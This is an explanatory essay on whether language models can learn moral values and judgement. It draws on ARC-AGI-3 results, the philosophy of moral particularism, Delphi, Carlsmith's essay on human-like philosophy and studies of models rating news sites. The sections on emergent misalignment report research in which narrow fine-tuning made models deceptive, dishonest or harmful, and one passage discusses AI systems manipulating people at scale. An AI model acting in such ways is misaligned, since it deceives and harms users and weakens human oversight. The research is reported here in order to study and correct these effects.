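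By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, this is the setting for comparing models from different companies on equal terms. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own system for preserving the model's reasoning. With that system, at its highest reasoning effort, it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

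Astra's notes partly show how it did this. It invented a compact notation for each game that recorded where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next. When the testers let it run its own code, it wrote programs that predicted the next state of a game and checked the predictions against what happened. AlphaZero could search because its designers supplied the rules of chess, whereas Astra first had to infer the rules, which it did within a single game.

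This is strong evidence against the view that such systems can only repeat what is in their training data, but it doesn't show how far the ability extends. The format had been public since March, so training on similar games may explain part of the rise. ARC Prize also points out that the games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, unlike most real-world situations.

ARC-AGI-3 measures generalisation in skill, including skill at discovering someone else's goal. Discovering a game's goal involves working out which outcomes are good, as evaluative judgement does, but the designers fixed the goal in advance, and players learn that they guessed it correctly when they finish the level. A person who leaves a job gets no such confirmation.

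### How narrow training can change conduct broadly

Some of the best evidence on how evaluative tendencies generalise comes from Betley and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, could make it behave badly on unrelated tasks. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A system is misaligned when it behaves in ways that conflict with what people want from it, such as deceiving users or recommending something harmful.

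*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar result. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice. The model's share of misaligned answers on a general test rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

A possible explanation is that the training examples underdetermine the rule the network learns. Thousands of examples of reckless financial advice fit the rule "give bad advice" as well as they fit "give reckless financial advice". If the network already has some internal feature that separates good advice from bad, a small shift in that feature would lower the loss on every example. Learning a rule that applied only to finance would require a further distinction, which would not lower the loss on these examples any further.

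*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) gives this explanation some support. The numbers inside a network at any moment, called its activity, define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a subspace is a small set of directions in that space. The researchers identified a subspace that existed before the narrow fine-tuning and seemed to carry the misalignment. When they removed activity along those directions throughout the fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, and the answers became more coherent. Adding activity along the same directions to the original model made it give misaligned answers without any fine-tuning, and adding more activity produced more of them.

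The researchers got the same result after excluding the subspace's overlap with a direction associated with the model's general behaviour as an assistant. This is evidence against the possibility that the intervention worked by disrupting that behaviour. Other researchers got reductions at two more model sizes.

The misalignment spreads unevenly, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used the network's internal responses to questions before the fine-tuning to partly predict which questions would later get misaligned answers. Apparently, the narrow examples cause the misalignment, and the earlier training influences where it appears.

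Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes it as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor features of the training data. A few good examples at first seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on how long the answers were in the good and bad examples. When the researchers matched the lengths and kept the content the same, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

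These findings are compatible if the effect is common but its size and persistence depend on details. The measured rates should also be treated with caution, because another language model usually grades the answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the rate changed substantially when the same answers were scored with different judges or thresholds. A model damaged by fine-tuning may also give harmful answers because it has become less capable, and the usual measure can't distinguish this from misalignment. Researchers still dispute why narrow examples have such broad effects.

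Even so, the evidence suggests that language models store at least some evaluative dispositions in a general form. If a model had learned a separate rule for each topic, we wouldn't expect training on financial advice to make it less honest. A general disposition can apply to cases that nobody foresaw, which is encouraging. But developers can't assume that a change will stay within the area they trained on, or that it will extend in the direction they intended. Finer standards don't necessarily spread as widely as a general tendency towards good or bad conduct. Models fine-tuned on the publishing standards of management journals, for example, did little better in other fields than a good general model.

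A model whose conduct has changed may still be able to tell good answers from bad. The researchers who fine-tuned a model on risky financial advice took the direction associated with honesty in the original model and added it to the misaligned one. The misaligned model's honesty score rose from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, higher than the original model's, but its share of misaligned answers fell only from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* concludes that the fine-tuning had left the honesty direction intact. Similarly, a chess network can rate the position after the right move highly and still recommend a worse move.

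### Measuring evaluation in new cases

Tests of emergent misalignment measure evaluative conduct outside the training examples, unlike the maths questions, medical exams and games. But they mostly detect answers that are plainly bad. Grading an answer that encourages fraud is much easier than grading advice to a patient who has good reasons for and against an operation. A model could pass every such test and still give poor advice when the options are close in merit.

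Researchers can measure a model's consistency without knowing the right answer. Cocchieri and colleagues report how often a model gives the same answer to every version of a question, whether or not that answer is correct. The same approach would work for advice. If a chatbot tells someone to leave a job, then changes its recommendation when the person describes the same facts in a different order, at least one of the recommendations is unreliable. The hospital's model could fail such a test by ranking a patient differently when the patient's name is changed.

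Testing for consistency can expose some bad judgement, but a model may still apply the wrong rule consistently. A triage model that always puts the oldest patient first would give the same answer however staff worded the case. To discover the error, researchers would have to present a gravely ill young patient alongside an older, less ill one, and they could call the result an error only because people agree on who should be treated first.

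Adding such patients to the training records would rule out "treat the oldest", but if the less ill patients could safely wait, "treat the sickest" and "save the most years of life" would both still fit the records. These two rules conflict when an 80-year-old and a slightly less ill 20-year-old arrive together and neither would survive a delay. Even if a model could forecast perfectly how long each would live with treatment, the hospital's staff could still disagree about whom to treat first.

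## Is there a pattern in values for a machine to learn?

The same hospital records can fit different rules about whom to treat first. Yet people learn words such as "cruel", "fair" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples and mostly agree when applying them to new cases. Some philosophers conclude that the cases each word applies to must have something in common that a learner can pick up. Others think that wrong actions may have nothing in common except being wrong. If that is true in a strong enough sense, there may be no pattern for a machine to learn.

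### The argument that there must be a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, give an example of how facts change a moral verdict. We learn that someone broke a promise, and we judge the action wrong. Then we learn that breaking the promise saved a life, and we judge it right. When we learn that many more people died as a result, we return to our first verdict. Each new piece of information is descriptive, meaning that it contains no judgement about what is good or bad.

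Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, sets out the argument of Jackson and his co-authors in detail before criticising it. Each of us has encountered only a finite number of wrong actions, but we can often tell whether a new action is wrong. The best explanation, they argue, is that wrong actions share a descriptive feature that we learned to recognise when we learned the word "wrong". The feature may be enormously complex, and people who have learned it may be unable to state it.

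The pattern may also be a combination of features. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that games have only a family resemblance. One game may share a feature F1 with a second, which shares F2 with a third, which shares F3 with a fourth, though no feature belongs to all four. Jackson and colleagues reply that each of these games still has F1, F2 or F3. Tsu accepts that such a combination needn't be trivial. We can check whether a new game has F1, F2 or F3, whereas a bare list such as "chess or tennis or poker" doesn't help with a game that isn't on it.

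Their other argument starts from supervenience, the principle that two actions can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Someone who defends abortion but opposes infanticide, for example, has to say what the relevant difference is. Jackson and colleagues conclude that moral words apply because of descriptive facts. If right actions had no descriptive pattern in common, they argue, it would be incredible that we use "right" so consistently.

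Supervenience alone doesn't make values learnable, though. Suppose ten yes-or-no facts fully describe any action, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible descriptions. Supervenience guarantees only that each description has a single verdict, right or wrong. A learner who has seen the verdicts on 1,000 of them still has 24 to fill in, and there are 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, ways to do so. Any given unseen action is wrong in exactly half of these. Without some further regularity, such as similar actions tending to get similar verdicts, the 1,000 examples don't help the learner predict the next verdict. So the argument for a learnable pattern depends mostly on people's success in judging new cases.

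### What particularists reject

Moral particularists deny that morality depends on principles. Jonathan Dancy, the most prominent of them, bases his particularism on holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of one action need not count in favour of every action that has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it in one situation, a reason not to make it in another, and no reason either way in a third.

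Holism rules out some simple formulas. Let *J* be 1 if someone tells a joke and 0 otherwise, and let *F* be 1 at a funeral and 0 at a party. A weighted sum *aJ* + *bF* can't score the joke as good at the party and bad at the funeral, because telling it adds *a* in both places. The formula *J* − 2*JF* can, because the joke adds 1 at the party and subtracts 1 at the funeral. Neural networks routinely learn such interactions, so holism is a problem for weighted sums like the ones Dawes used to predict students' performance, but not for pattern recognition in general.

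Philosophers who defend principles similarly argue that the ways in which context changes a reason may follow a principle. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would be "cosmic accidents". That might not matter to someone who only wants reliable verdicts, since a machine can use an accidental regularity for as long as it lasts. But we'd have no reason to expect the regularity to continue in unfamiliar cases.

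John McDowell has a different objection. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) compares moral knowledge to perception. A virtuous person knows what to do on each occasion by seeing the situation in a distinctive way, rather than by applying universal principles. In a 1981 essay, he added that supervenience doesn't guarantee a descriptive pattern. However many cruel acts we listed in purely descriptive terms, there might be no way to see from the descriptions why just these acts belong together without first understanding cruelty.

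Shapelessness is the thesis that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that can be described in non-evaluative terms. McDowell can agree with Jackson and colleagues that people apply moral words successfully to new cases, and that two cases can't differ morally without differing in some other way. But he denies that these claims imply a non-evaluative pattern.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, separates two versions of the shapelessness thesis. The modest version concerns only the meanings of words. It holds that understanding "cruel" doesn't give anyone a descriptive pattern that covers all cruel acts. Such a pattern could still exist and be discovered, just as people used the word "water" long before chemists found out what all water has in common. The strong version denies that any such pattern exists, however much we learn about which acts are cruel. Even a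 pattern too complex for human language or thought would refute it.

Only the strong version would be a problem for machine learning, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument for it in the literature. McDowell claimed only to be removing a prejudice in favour of patterns. Väyrynen leaves open whether the strong version is true.

He also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not unique to values. The states we call "pain" may share no non-psychological feature, and the same may be true of the states we call "belief". Yet language models use both words competently in most conversations. If these words are shapeless, then shapelessness doesn't prevent a machine from learning to use a word from text.

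### Learning without a common feature

Tsu attacks the claim that learning a word requires a feature common to everything the word applies to, starting with an objection from Jay Garfield. If people with limited minds can learn a common feature, it should have a short, clear description, but nobody has managed to give one even for "game". Machine learning has made this objection much weaker by showing that a regularity can be learned without anyone having put it into words. Leela's network can recognise many winning sacrifices in chess, though nobody has written down the pattern it uses. People can do this too. The nurses who could tell that a newborn had an infection could not at first explain how they did it.

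Another objection comes from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. If we recognised birds by a feature they all share, it isn't obvious why penguins should take longer. Rosch proposed that we instead learn a prototype, which is a set of features that typical birds have. We then compare new animals with it. Klein's fire commanders seemed to recognise fires in much the same way.

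In the 1990s the philosopher Paul Churchland extended this idea to morality. Training divides a neural network's possible states of activity into regions around typical examples. In Churchland's view, a child learns moral prototypes such as cruelty or betrayal in a similar way, and recognising a betrayal means that the brain's activity falls in the region for betrayal. He saw moral rules as only a rough summary of what the child has learned.

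Suppose a learner has two prototypes of lying, and rates each lie from 0 to 10 on the harm to the listener and the gain to the liar. The prototype of fraud is at (8, 9), and the prototype of a white lie is at (1, 1). A doctor hides a fatal diagnosis to spare a patient distress, and the learner rates this lie at (6, 1). Its distance to fraud is √(2² + 8²) = 8.2 and its distance to the white lie is √(5² + 0²) = 5, so the learner classes it as a white lie. But if squared differences in harm count four times as much, the distances become √(16 + 64) = 8.9 and √(100 + 0) = 10, and the doctor's lie is closer to fraud.

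The two calculations use the same prototypes and the same facts. They differ only in the measure of similarity, which contains the evaluative judgement about how much harm matters. Tsu makes a related objection to Jackson and colleagues, who say that we apply the same word to similar things but don't say what makes things similar. Training can adjust the measure, but only as far as the examples require.

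Tsu takes Rosch's theory as evidence that there may be no common feature to learn. Jackson and colleagues could reply that being "closer to this prototype than to any other" is itself a complex descriptive feature, which penguins also have. The dispute is then partly about whether to call this feature a pattern, but a machine can apply the rule either way.

Exceptions are less of a problem than they might seem. The philosopher John Horty holds that part of knowing a concept is knowing its defaults, which are generalisations that apply unless something defeats them. If we hear that Tweety is a bird, we infer that it can fly, but we withdraw the inference if we learn that it is a penguin. "Lying is wrong" may be a default too, defeated in a card game where bluffing is part of the fun. If so, the promise-breaking example is a series of defaults and defeaters, and a learner has to know which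 facts defeat which defaults.

In work published in 2006, Marcello Guarini tested Dancy's suggestion that a machine could learn moral classification without principles. He trained small neural networks on short descriptions of people killing others or allowing them to die, along with their motives or the consequences. Each action was labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The networks could then classify many new cases without being given a rule. Guarini concluded that some moral classification is possible without explicit principles. However, he thought that revising a verdict after comparing it with others was easier to explain if the reasoner used principles. His cases were extremely simple, and he had already done a large part of the moral judgement by choosing the features that described them.

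Tsu's most useful example for machine learning is jade. The name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. He uses them to show that people can apply a word consistently to things that are quite unlike each other. A classifier trained on samples of both minerals could learn to do the same, but one trained only on jadeite would have no basis for including nephrite. If wrong actions also come in several very different kinds, a model could judge every kind in its training corpus correctly and still miss a new one. Testing the model on held-out cases from the same corpus would not reveal this problem.

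### Patterns that nobody can write down

Particularists often argue that morality is uncodifiable, meaning that no finite set of principles connects descriptive facts to moral verdicts. Uncodifiability is easily confused with the claim that morality can't be learned from cases. Furlan (2024), in *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification*, accepts that morality is uncodifiable but thinks it can still have a pattern. He says Jackson and colleagues offer a false choice between a perfect correlation and pure randomness. For example, nearly all crows are black, which is a real pattern even though it doesn't guarantee the colour of the next crow.

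Furlan mainly criticises medical ethicists who start with a few general principles, such as respecting the patient's choices and avoiding harm, and make them more specific whenever they conflict. Many in the field work this way. He argues that this would eventually produce something like the US tax code, which he puts at 70,000 pages, because people would need more rules to settle conflicts between the existing ones and to explain how to apply each one. Furlan recommends cultivating good judgement about particular cases instead.

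This is an argument against writing values down, and if anything it favours learning them from examples. A person can't consult 70,000 pages before answering a question, but a language model with billions of parameters applies everything it has learned each time it runs. However, nobody can read those parameters and object to them as a patient can with a written principle, so the model may have learned a regularity that people would reject if they could see it.

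Even moral skill that isn't written down as rules may depend on a fairly orderly world. The philosophers Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that people can reliably gain moral knowledge only if a limited number of considerations matter, and only if the facts that defeat or enable them do so in regular ways. Critics reply that these conditions are too strict. Some particularists think moral wisdom is a skill that covers a wide range of situations but can fail in completely new ones. If they're right, a machine that learned human moral skill perfectly could also fail in completely new situations.

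Particularists also have to explain how anyone acquires the skill. Dancy described the virtuous person as having a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters. Nate Jackson (2016), who is sympathetic to particularism, says that if particularists could make no sense of moral education, this would be a serious objection to their view. An ability with no content would be as mysterious in a child as in a machine. McDowell explains more about how people acquire the skill, since he thinks upbringing gives them a shared way of seeing things.

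### What settles the next case?

McDowell's account comes from Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following. Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, insisting that this is the same rule. All the earlier numbers fit "add 2 up to 1,000 and then add 4" just as well as they fit "add 2". The teacher could explain the rule in words, but the pupil might understand the explanation in an equally strange way.

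This goes further than statistical underdetermination, where we know which rule we want but the data also fit other rules. The philosopher Saul Kripke used Wittgenstein's discussion to ask what makes it true that we meant "add 2", since we have worked out only finitely many sums. The same question arises for "cruel". If past uses of the word don't determine whether it applies to a new act, something else must determine it.

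McDowell answers that people share what Wittgenstein called a form of life. He quotes the philosopher Stanley Cavell, who includes in this our shared sense of humour and of what is outrageous, what counts as a rebuke and what is similar to what. We agree about the next case because we react alike, and no further rule underlies those reactions. McDowell's view is often called response-dependent because people's responses are part of what unites cruel acts.

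Tsu illustrates this with the Chinese concept of filial piety. An old man puts on colourful clothes and dances in front of his aged parents. Someone brought up in the tradition can see this as an act of devotion. An outsider could watch several such performances, notice exactly what they have in common, and still not understand why they count as filial piety, let alone what else would.

A language model has one advantage over this outsider, who sees only the dancing. Its training corpus contains stories about devoted children, praise for them, and arguments about what children owe their parents. Shapelessness concerns patterns described in non-evaluative terms, but human text is full of evaluative terms. A model can learn how "devoted" relates to "ungrateful" and "dutiful", and which reactions people report to which acts. So a machine might still be able to learn evaluative words from text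 even if the strong version of shapelessness were true.

Emergent misalignment suggests that models learn general evaluative distinctions. But a general distinction between good and bad advice is much coarser than a shared sense of what is outrageous or tactful. Text also leaves out reactions people never write down and over-represents people who write a lot.

Agreeing with people on every case in the corpus doesn't guarantee that a model will agree with them on new cases, either. People's shared reactions depend on similar bodies and upbringings as well as on similar examples. A network has no body or upbringing, so it may group cases differently. KataGo, for example, kept losing to new rings that a human player would have treated much like the old ones. A model could likewise use "cruel" as we do in every familiar case and then, like Wittgenstein's pupil, go on in a way that no person would.

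### Delphi

In 2021 Liwei Jiang and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington tested how far a language model could learn moral reactions directly. They built Delphi by fine-tuning one on 1.7 million examples of people's moral judgements about everyday situations described in ordinary language. Paid online crowd workers made many of these judgements, and many of the situations came from internet forums and advice columns. A user could type in a new situation and get a short verdict, such as "It's wrong" or "It's okay".

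Delphi could often adjust its verdicts to the kind of change in the facts that Jackson and colleagues describe. It judged that killing a bear is wrong, that killing a bear to save your child is okay, and that killing a bear to please your child is wrong. It also judged that exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child is wrong, so it hadn't simply learned to approve of anything done to save a child. People who checked its verdicts agreed with about 92% of them, compared with about 52% for GPT-3, a much larger model of the time without Delphi's special training.

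Some of Delphi's other verdicts were terrible. After the researchers put it online, users found that it rated committing genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. This is probably because making people happy usually does make an action better in everyday situations, and Delphi applied that default to a case where it fails completely. An accuracy of 92% on everyday situations is weak evidence of how Delphi handles such cases, because most everyday situations are easy and few involve anything as extreme.

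Zeerak Talat and colleagues criticised the project itself as well as its errors. They argued that a large collection of crowd workers' judgements describes what those workers think, and that a system which uses it to judge new situations turns the description into a prescription. Combining the judgements also hides disagreement and makes the views of a particular group seem generally authoritative.

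Jiang and colleagues replied that Delphi was a research prototype for modelling people's moral judgements and was not meant to give moral advice. In their 2025 journal article, they described Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, and they acknowledged its limited cultural awareness and pervasive biases. This answers the charge that they were claiming moral authority. But it also means that the 92% measures agreement with a particular population, so showing that Delphi gives good advice would require a separate argument.

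McDowell holds that shared reactions help to settle which verdicts are correct, so on his view the gap between reactions and correct verdicts may look smaller. But he means the reactions of people who fully understand the concept and have learned to see situations well. Someone paid to label hundreds of one-line descriptions may react to a situation quite differently than they would if it happened to a friend.

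Delphi also labelled descriptions whose facts someone else had already chosen. In the promise-breaking example, each added fact changed the verdict, but someone had to realise that those facts were worth mentioning. Similarly, a person who asks a chatbot whether to leave a job has already decided what to include. An adviser with good judgement might ask about what is missing, but learning to label one-line situations doesn't train a system to do that.

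### Extending values to unfamiliar cases

Delphi was trained mostly on familiar situations. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Joe Carlsmith focuses on situations that nobody has met before. Carlsmith is a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, but he wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that much of philosophy is deciding how to extend our concepts to unusual cases, which makes it a human method of out-of-distribution generalisation.

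Philosophers might propose that the right action is whichever produces the most pleasure, and then ask what this implies in an invented case where killing one person would save five. If the answer seems clearly wrong, they may change the theory, or they may find the theory so plausible that they reject the intuition instead. The aim is reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and verdicts on cases fit together. Both the intuitions and the principles can be revised, unlike in ordinary training, where the labels stay the same and only the parameters change.

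Two people could go through this process carefully and end up in different places. Carlsmith gives the example of whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments, and doubts that there is a single correct way to extend our existing moral practices to this question. We may still care which way an AI system extends them, because one way is ours, even if it is complicated, depends on accidents of human psychology, and is hard for us to describe. He therefore writes of "human-like" philosophy instead of correct philosophy. He leaves open whether ethics has objectively correct answers, but suspects that teaching a machine to do ethics may be more like raising it in a culture than teaching it mathematics.

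This is close to McDowell's view that shared reactions settle the next case, and it has the same difficulty. People differ in how they react and how they reflect on their reactions, so "ours" may not pick out a single way of going on. Carlsmith accepts this and compares it to the question of whose values an AI system should follow. For advice to a particular patient, the obvious answer is the patient's own way of reflecting, but a model trained on everyone's text has learned a mixture of different people's ways.

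Carlsmith separates the capability to do human-like philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability eventually, because a system that is better than people at everything will also be better at working out how people would extend their concepts. Disposition concerns him more, since a system could correctly predict what people would conclude on reflection and still act on something else. Leela's overridden solutions are a simple example of a system finding the right answer and not acting on it, though the cause seems to have been caution rather than a different aim.

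His main example is manipulation. Brainwashing is obviously manipulative, but it is much less clear when emotional rhetoric is. An AI system that could predict people's reactions far better than any parent or advertiser would face this question all the time, in forms that people have never had to deal with. It couldn't always ask people for an answer. The situation might be too complicated for them to understand, or there might be no time. Or the system might foresee that their answer would depend on how it worded the question, so asking would itself raise the problem of manipulation.

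A chatbot that advises someone about an operation already faces a mild form of this. It can say that 80% of patients recover fully or that 20% end up paralysed. If it can predict that a patient will accept the operation after hearing the first figure and refuse it after hearing the second, no way of presenting the facts leaves the decision entirely to the patient. Giving both figures is clearly better, but the chatbot still has to choose the order and the tone.

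Carlsmith doesn't think every such question is dangerous. People constantly get philosophical questions wrong, usually without serious harm. The answer may matter less in borderline cases, where it's unclear whether a concept applies. An AI system also doesn't need subtle philosophy to recognise that killing people or lying about its motives is unacceptable. The risk is greatest when an error is hard to see and has lasting effects, for example if AI systems gradually came to manipulate people on a large scale.

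Other alignment researchers call this problem value generalisation, which means carrying values over correctly to situations outside the training data. Some of them are less confident than Carlsmith that AI systems will learn to do this by default. They want to give AI systems early on an explicit method for extending values, starting with the ability to notice that a situation is unfamiliar and that the usual description of it may be misleading. KataGo lacked that ability when it faced the rings. No one has yet shown that such a method works, but if it did, a system could follow the extended values from the beginning, which would also help with disposition.

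Both approaches lack feedback. People can practise forecasting on short-term questions and check the results, but Carlsmith points out that ethics never provides this kind of test. We can observe that people changed their views or came to agree, but not whether they were right. He proposes training on excellent examples of people extending a concept while making a real decision, and studying how models revise their own principles when given the chance to reflect. But the people who choose the examples and assess the reflections would have to rely on their own judgement, which is least dependable in the unfamiliar cases where they most need help.

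## Is giving the right verdict the same as exercising judgement?

Even if a model extended our values to every unfamiliar case exactly as we would on reflection, some philosophers would deny that it had judged anything. They think judgement depends on how an adviser relates to the world as well as on its conclusions.

### Reckoning and judgement

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher and computer scientist, defends this view in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence: Reckoning and Judgment* (2019). Reckoning, which a pocket calculator can do, means manipulating representations, such as words or numbers, without any commitment to whether the world is as they represent it. Judgement is "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action", and it must suit the situation.

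For Smith, commitment to the world requires that a system's thoughts be about real things. The system must also be able to tell a thing from a representation of it, and to distinguish what is actual from what is only possible and from what is impossible. It must care about these distinctions, which requires a sense that something is at stake.

Suppose the file of a patient with back pain contains somebody else's scan. A system that only reckons treats the scan as one more input and reports an 80% chance of recovery as usual. A surgeon may notice that the scan shows metal screws in the spine, though this patient has never had surgery, and disregard it. She relies on the facts about the patient rather than the file, which is a simple case of what Smith means by deferring to the world.

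Smith thinks early AI failed because its designers assumed that the world is divided into neat objects with clear logical relations. Machine learning did better by finding huge numbers of weak correlations in details too fine for our ordinary categories. In his view this greatly improved the reckoning but added no judgement, because the systems still don't know what they are talking about. People supply the connection to the world when they interpret the output. Smith doesn't claim that only humans can judge, but he saw nothing in the methods of 2019, or in their proposed successors, that would lead to judgement.

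Smith's standard is demanding, and people often fail to meet it. A tired surgeon may go by the file too. A hospital choosing between a surgeon and a program needs to know how often each makes mistakes and how bad those mistakes are, which can't be worked out from the surgeon's capacity for judgement. Smith also gives no test for which tasks need judgement and which need only reckoning. Other philosophers would reject the division. Thomas Hobbes wrote in the 17th century that reason is "nothing but reckoning", and a utilitarian, who thinks the right action is the one with the best total consequences, could see good advice as a calculation that machines might do better than people.

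At least part of Smith's view is testable. A hospital could put the wrong scan into some test files and count how often a program flags the error. If the program flagged every one, Smith's defenders would have to say that it was still only reckoning, with more inputs than before.

### Rating news sources

Even when a model's verdicts match those of experts, it may reach them differently. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, looked for signs of this in how language models rate news sites. They gave six models the text of 2,286 English-language homepages and asked whether each site was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose staff assess news sites on accuracy, transparency and editorial standards.

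The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites but did worse on the reliable ones. Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of the 1,188 reliable sites unreliable, and GPT-4o mini called 32% of them unreliable. The models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites than with others. On a second set of expert ratings, they were often more than 90% accurate for sites of high or low credibility, but GPT-4o mini called 75% of the medium-credibility sites unreliable.

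Loru and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on word associations and prior statistical knowledge instead of reasoning about the content. They asked each model for keywords that explained its ratings. For reliable sites, the models tended to give words about neutrality and transparency. For unreliable ones, they gave "misinformation" and "conspiracy", and picked out words such as "trump", "biden" and "deep state" from the homepages. Keywords that only summarised the homepages were similar for both groups.

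The researchers also tested the models with just a site's web address. Without the homepage, Gemini's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both false alarms and misses, dropped only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT's from 0.79 to 0.77.

None of this shows how the models reached their ratings. A model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with what determined its answer, and Loru and colleagues call the keywords indirect evidence. A human expert who had carefully investigated a conspiracy site would probably also use the word "conspiracy" to describe it. The web-address test does show that the models have information about many outlets before reading them. But a librarian who recognises a newspaper's name uses the same kind of knowledge, and that knowledge may be better evidence than a homepage, which rarely shows whether the paper corrects its mistakes. The training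 corpus may also have contained the experts' ratings, in which case some of the agreement comes from memorising them.

In a second experiment, 50 untrained people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure with Italian-language sites. Both chose five of six criteria and ranked them, read the homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. On the 27 sites that both could assess, the system identified every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but did poorly on the reliable ones. The people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's.

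People and the model both ranked factual accuracy first. The model also put transparency about ownership in its top three, as professional fact-checkers might, while people rarely chose it and cared more about emotional language and professional writing. People therefore seem to have relied more on style than the model did, which is some evidence against the claim that models replace human reasoning with surface cues. Loru and colleagues say that people who put accuracy first were probably deliberating, while the model was applying learned associations. The experiment recorded only the rankings, so it can't show that people and the model reached them in these different ways.

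Researchers tested for look-ahead in the chess network Leela by changing its internal numbers, which changed the move it chose. A similar test for news ratings would keep the text the same and change only the suspected cue, for example by putting a respected newspaper's homepage under a conspiracy site's address. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) comes closer to this. It reports that the stated source systematically biased four models' evaluations of 4,800 statements. This is better evidence of what influences a verdict than the model's own keywords, but it doesn't show what the model does with the rest of the text.

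### Seven proposed differences

Quattrociocchi, who also worked on the news study, makes a more general case with Capraro and Perc in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They describe a language model's output as a random walk from token to token, and argue that nothing in this process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one. They also compare people and models at seven stages of judgement. The last column of the table gives an example of an error they associate with each difference.

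| Stage | People | Language models, according to Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Example of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Perceive the world and each other | Start from text | Reading a threat in a transcript as a neutral remark |
| Parsing | See people, objects and intentions | Cut text into tokens | Missing a prefix that negates a word |
| Experience | Remember events and understand objects and minds intuitively | Store associations between words | Accepting a physically impossible event |
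| Motivation | Have emotions and goals | Have no aims of their own | Accepting torture of a woman, but not harassment, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations | Failing on unfamiliar hypothetical causes |
| Metacognition | Notice uncertainty and can withhold judgement | Must always answer | Inventing facts with confidence |
| Value | Express what they care about and face the consequences | Predict likely words | None in particular |

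Several of these claims are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that language models lack metacognition entirely, yet the models trained on journal tiers were more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. They also say that models don't construct causal explanations, but GPT-6 Astra wrote and checked programs that predicted how unfamiliar games would respond. Researchers have also raised a model's honesty score by strengthening one direction in its internal activity, which would be surprising if nothing inside the model separated truth from falsehood. These findings are hard to reconcile with a complete absence of such abilities, though the abilities may be patchy, and a model can have them without using them when giving advice.

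Quattrociocchi and colleagues also think the main problem, which they call epistemia, persists even when a model's answers are accurate. In epistemia, plausible language replaces the evaluation of evidence, so people feel they know something without having done the work of judging. This is partly a complaint about the effect on users. A patient who accepts a surgeon's recommendation without asking for reasons hasn't done that work either, though the surgeon presumably has.

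### What "just pattern matching" leaves out

One of the researchers behind the idea of epistemia wrote in Scientific American that "where a human judges, a model correlates". Functionalists would question that contrast. They hold that a state is a belief, a desire or a judgement because of what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what it leads to, whatever it is made of. A surgeon's judgement also has a mechanism, neurons sending electrical and chemical signals, but describing that mechanism wouldn't show that she hadn't judged. In the same way, finding correlations might be how a machine judges.

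Calling a system "just a pattern matcher" also doesn't say what it computes. Neel Nanda and colleagues showed this in 2023 with a tiny transformer, which they trained to add numbers that wrap round at 113, as hours on a clock wrap round at 12. In this arithmetic, 100 + 50 = 37. The network first memorised the sums in its training data and failed on new ones. Then, after much more training, it suddenly became almost perfect on new sums too. When the researchers took it apart, they found that it was turning numbers into angles and adding them by rotation, with the help of identities such as

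cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.

Going 100/113 of the way round a circle and then another 50/113 makes one full turn plus 37/113, which gives the right answer, 37. "Pattern matching" describes the network equally well before and after the change, although only the later version could add numbers it hadn't seen together.

The functionalist reply removes a bad argument against machine judgement, but doesn't establish that any language model judges, because the model must still have the right process. Nobody has found a mechanism in a language model for weighing a patient's pain against the risk of paralysis that is understood as well as the one for addition. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) points out that researchers can trace some causes inside smaller models, but not well enough to confirm that a moral verdict rests on the considerations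 that matter.

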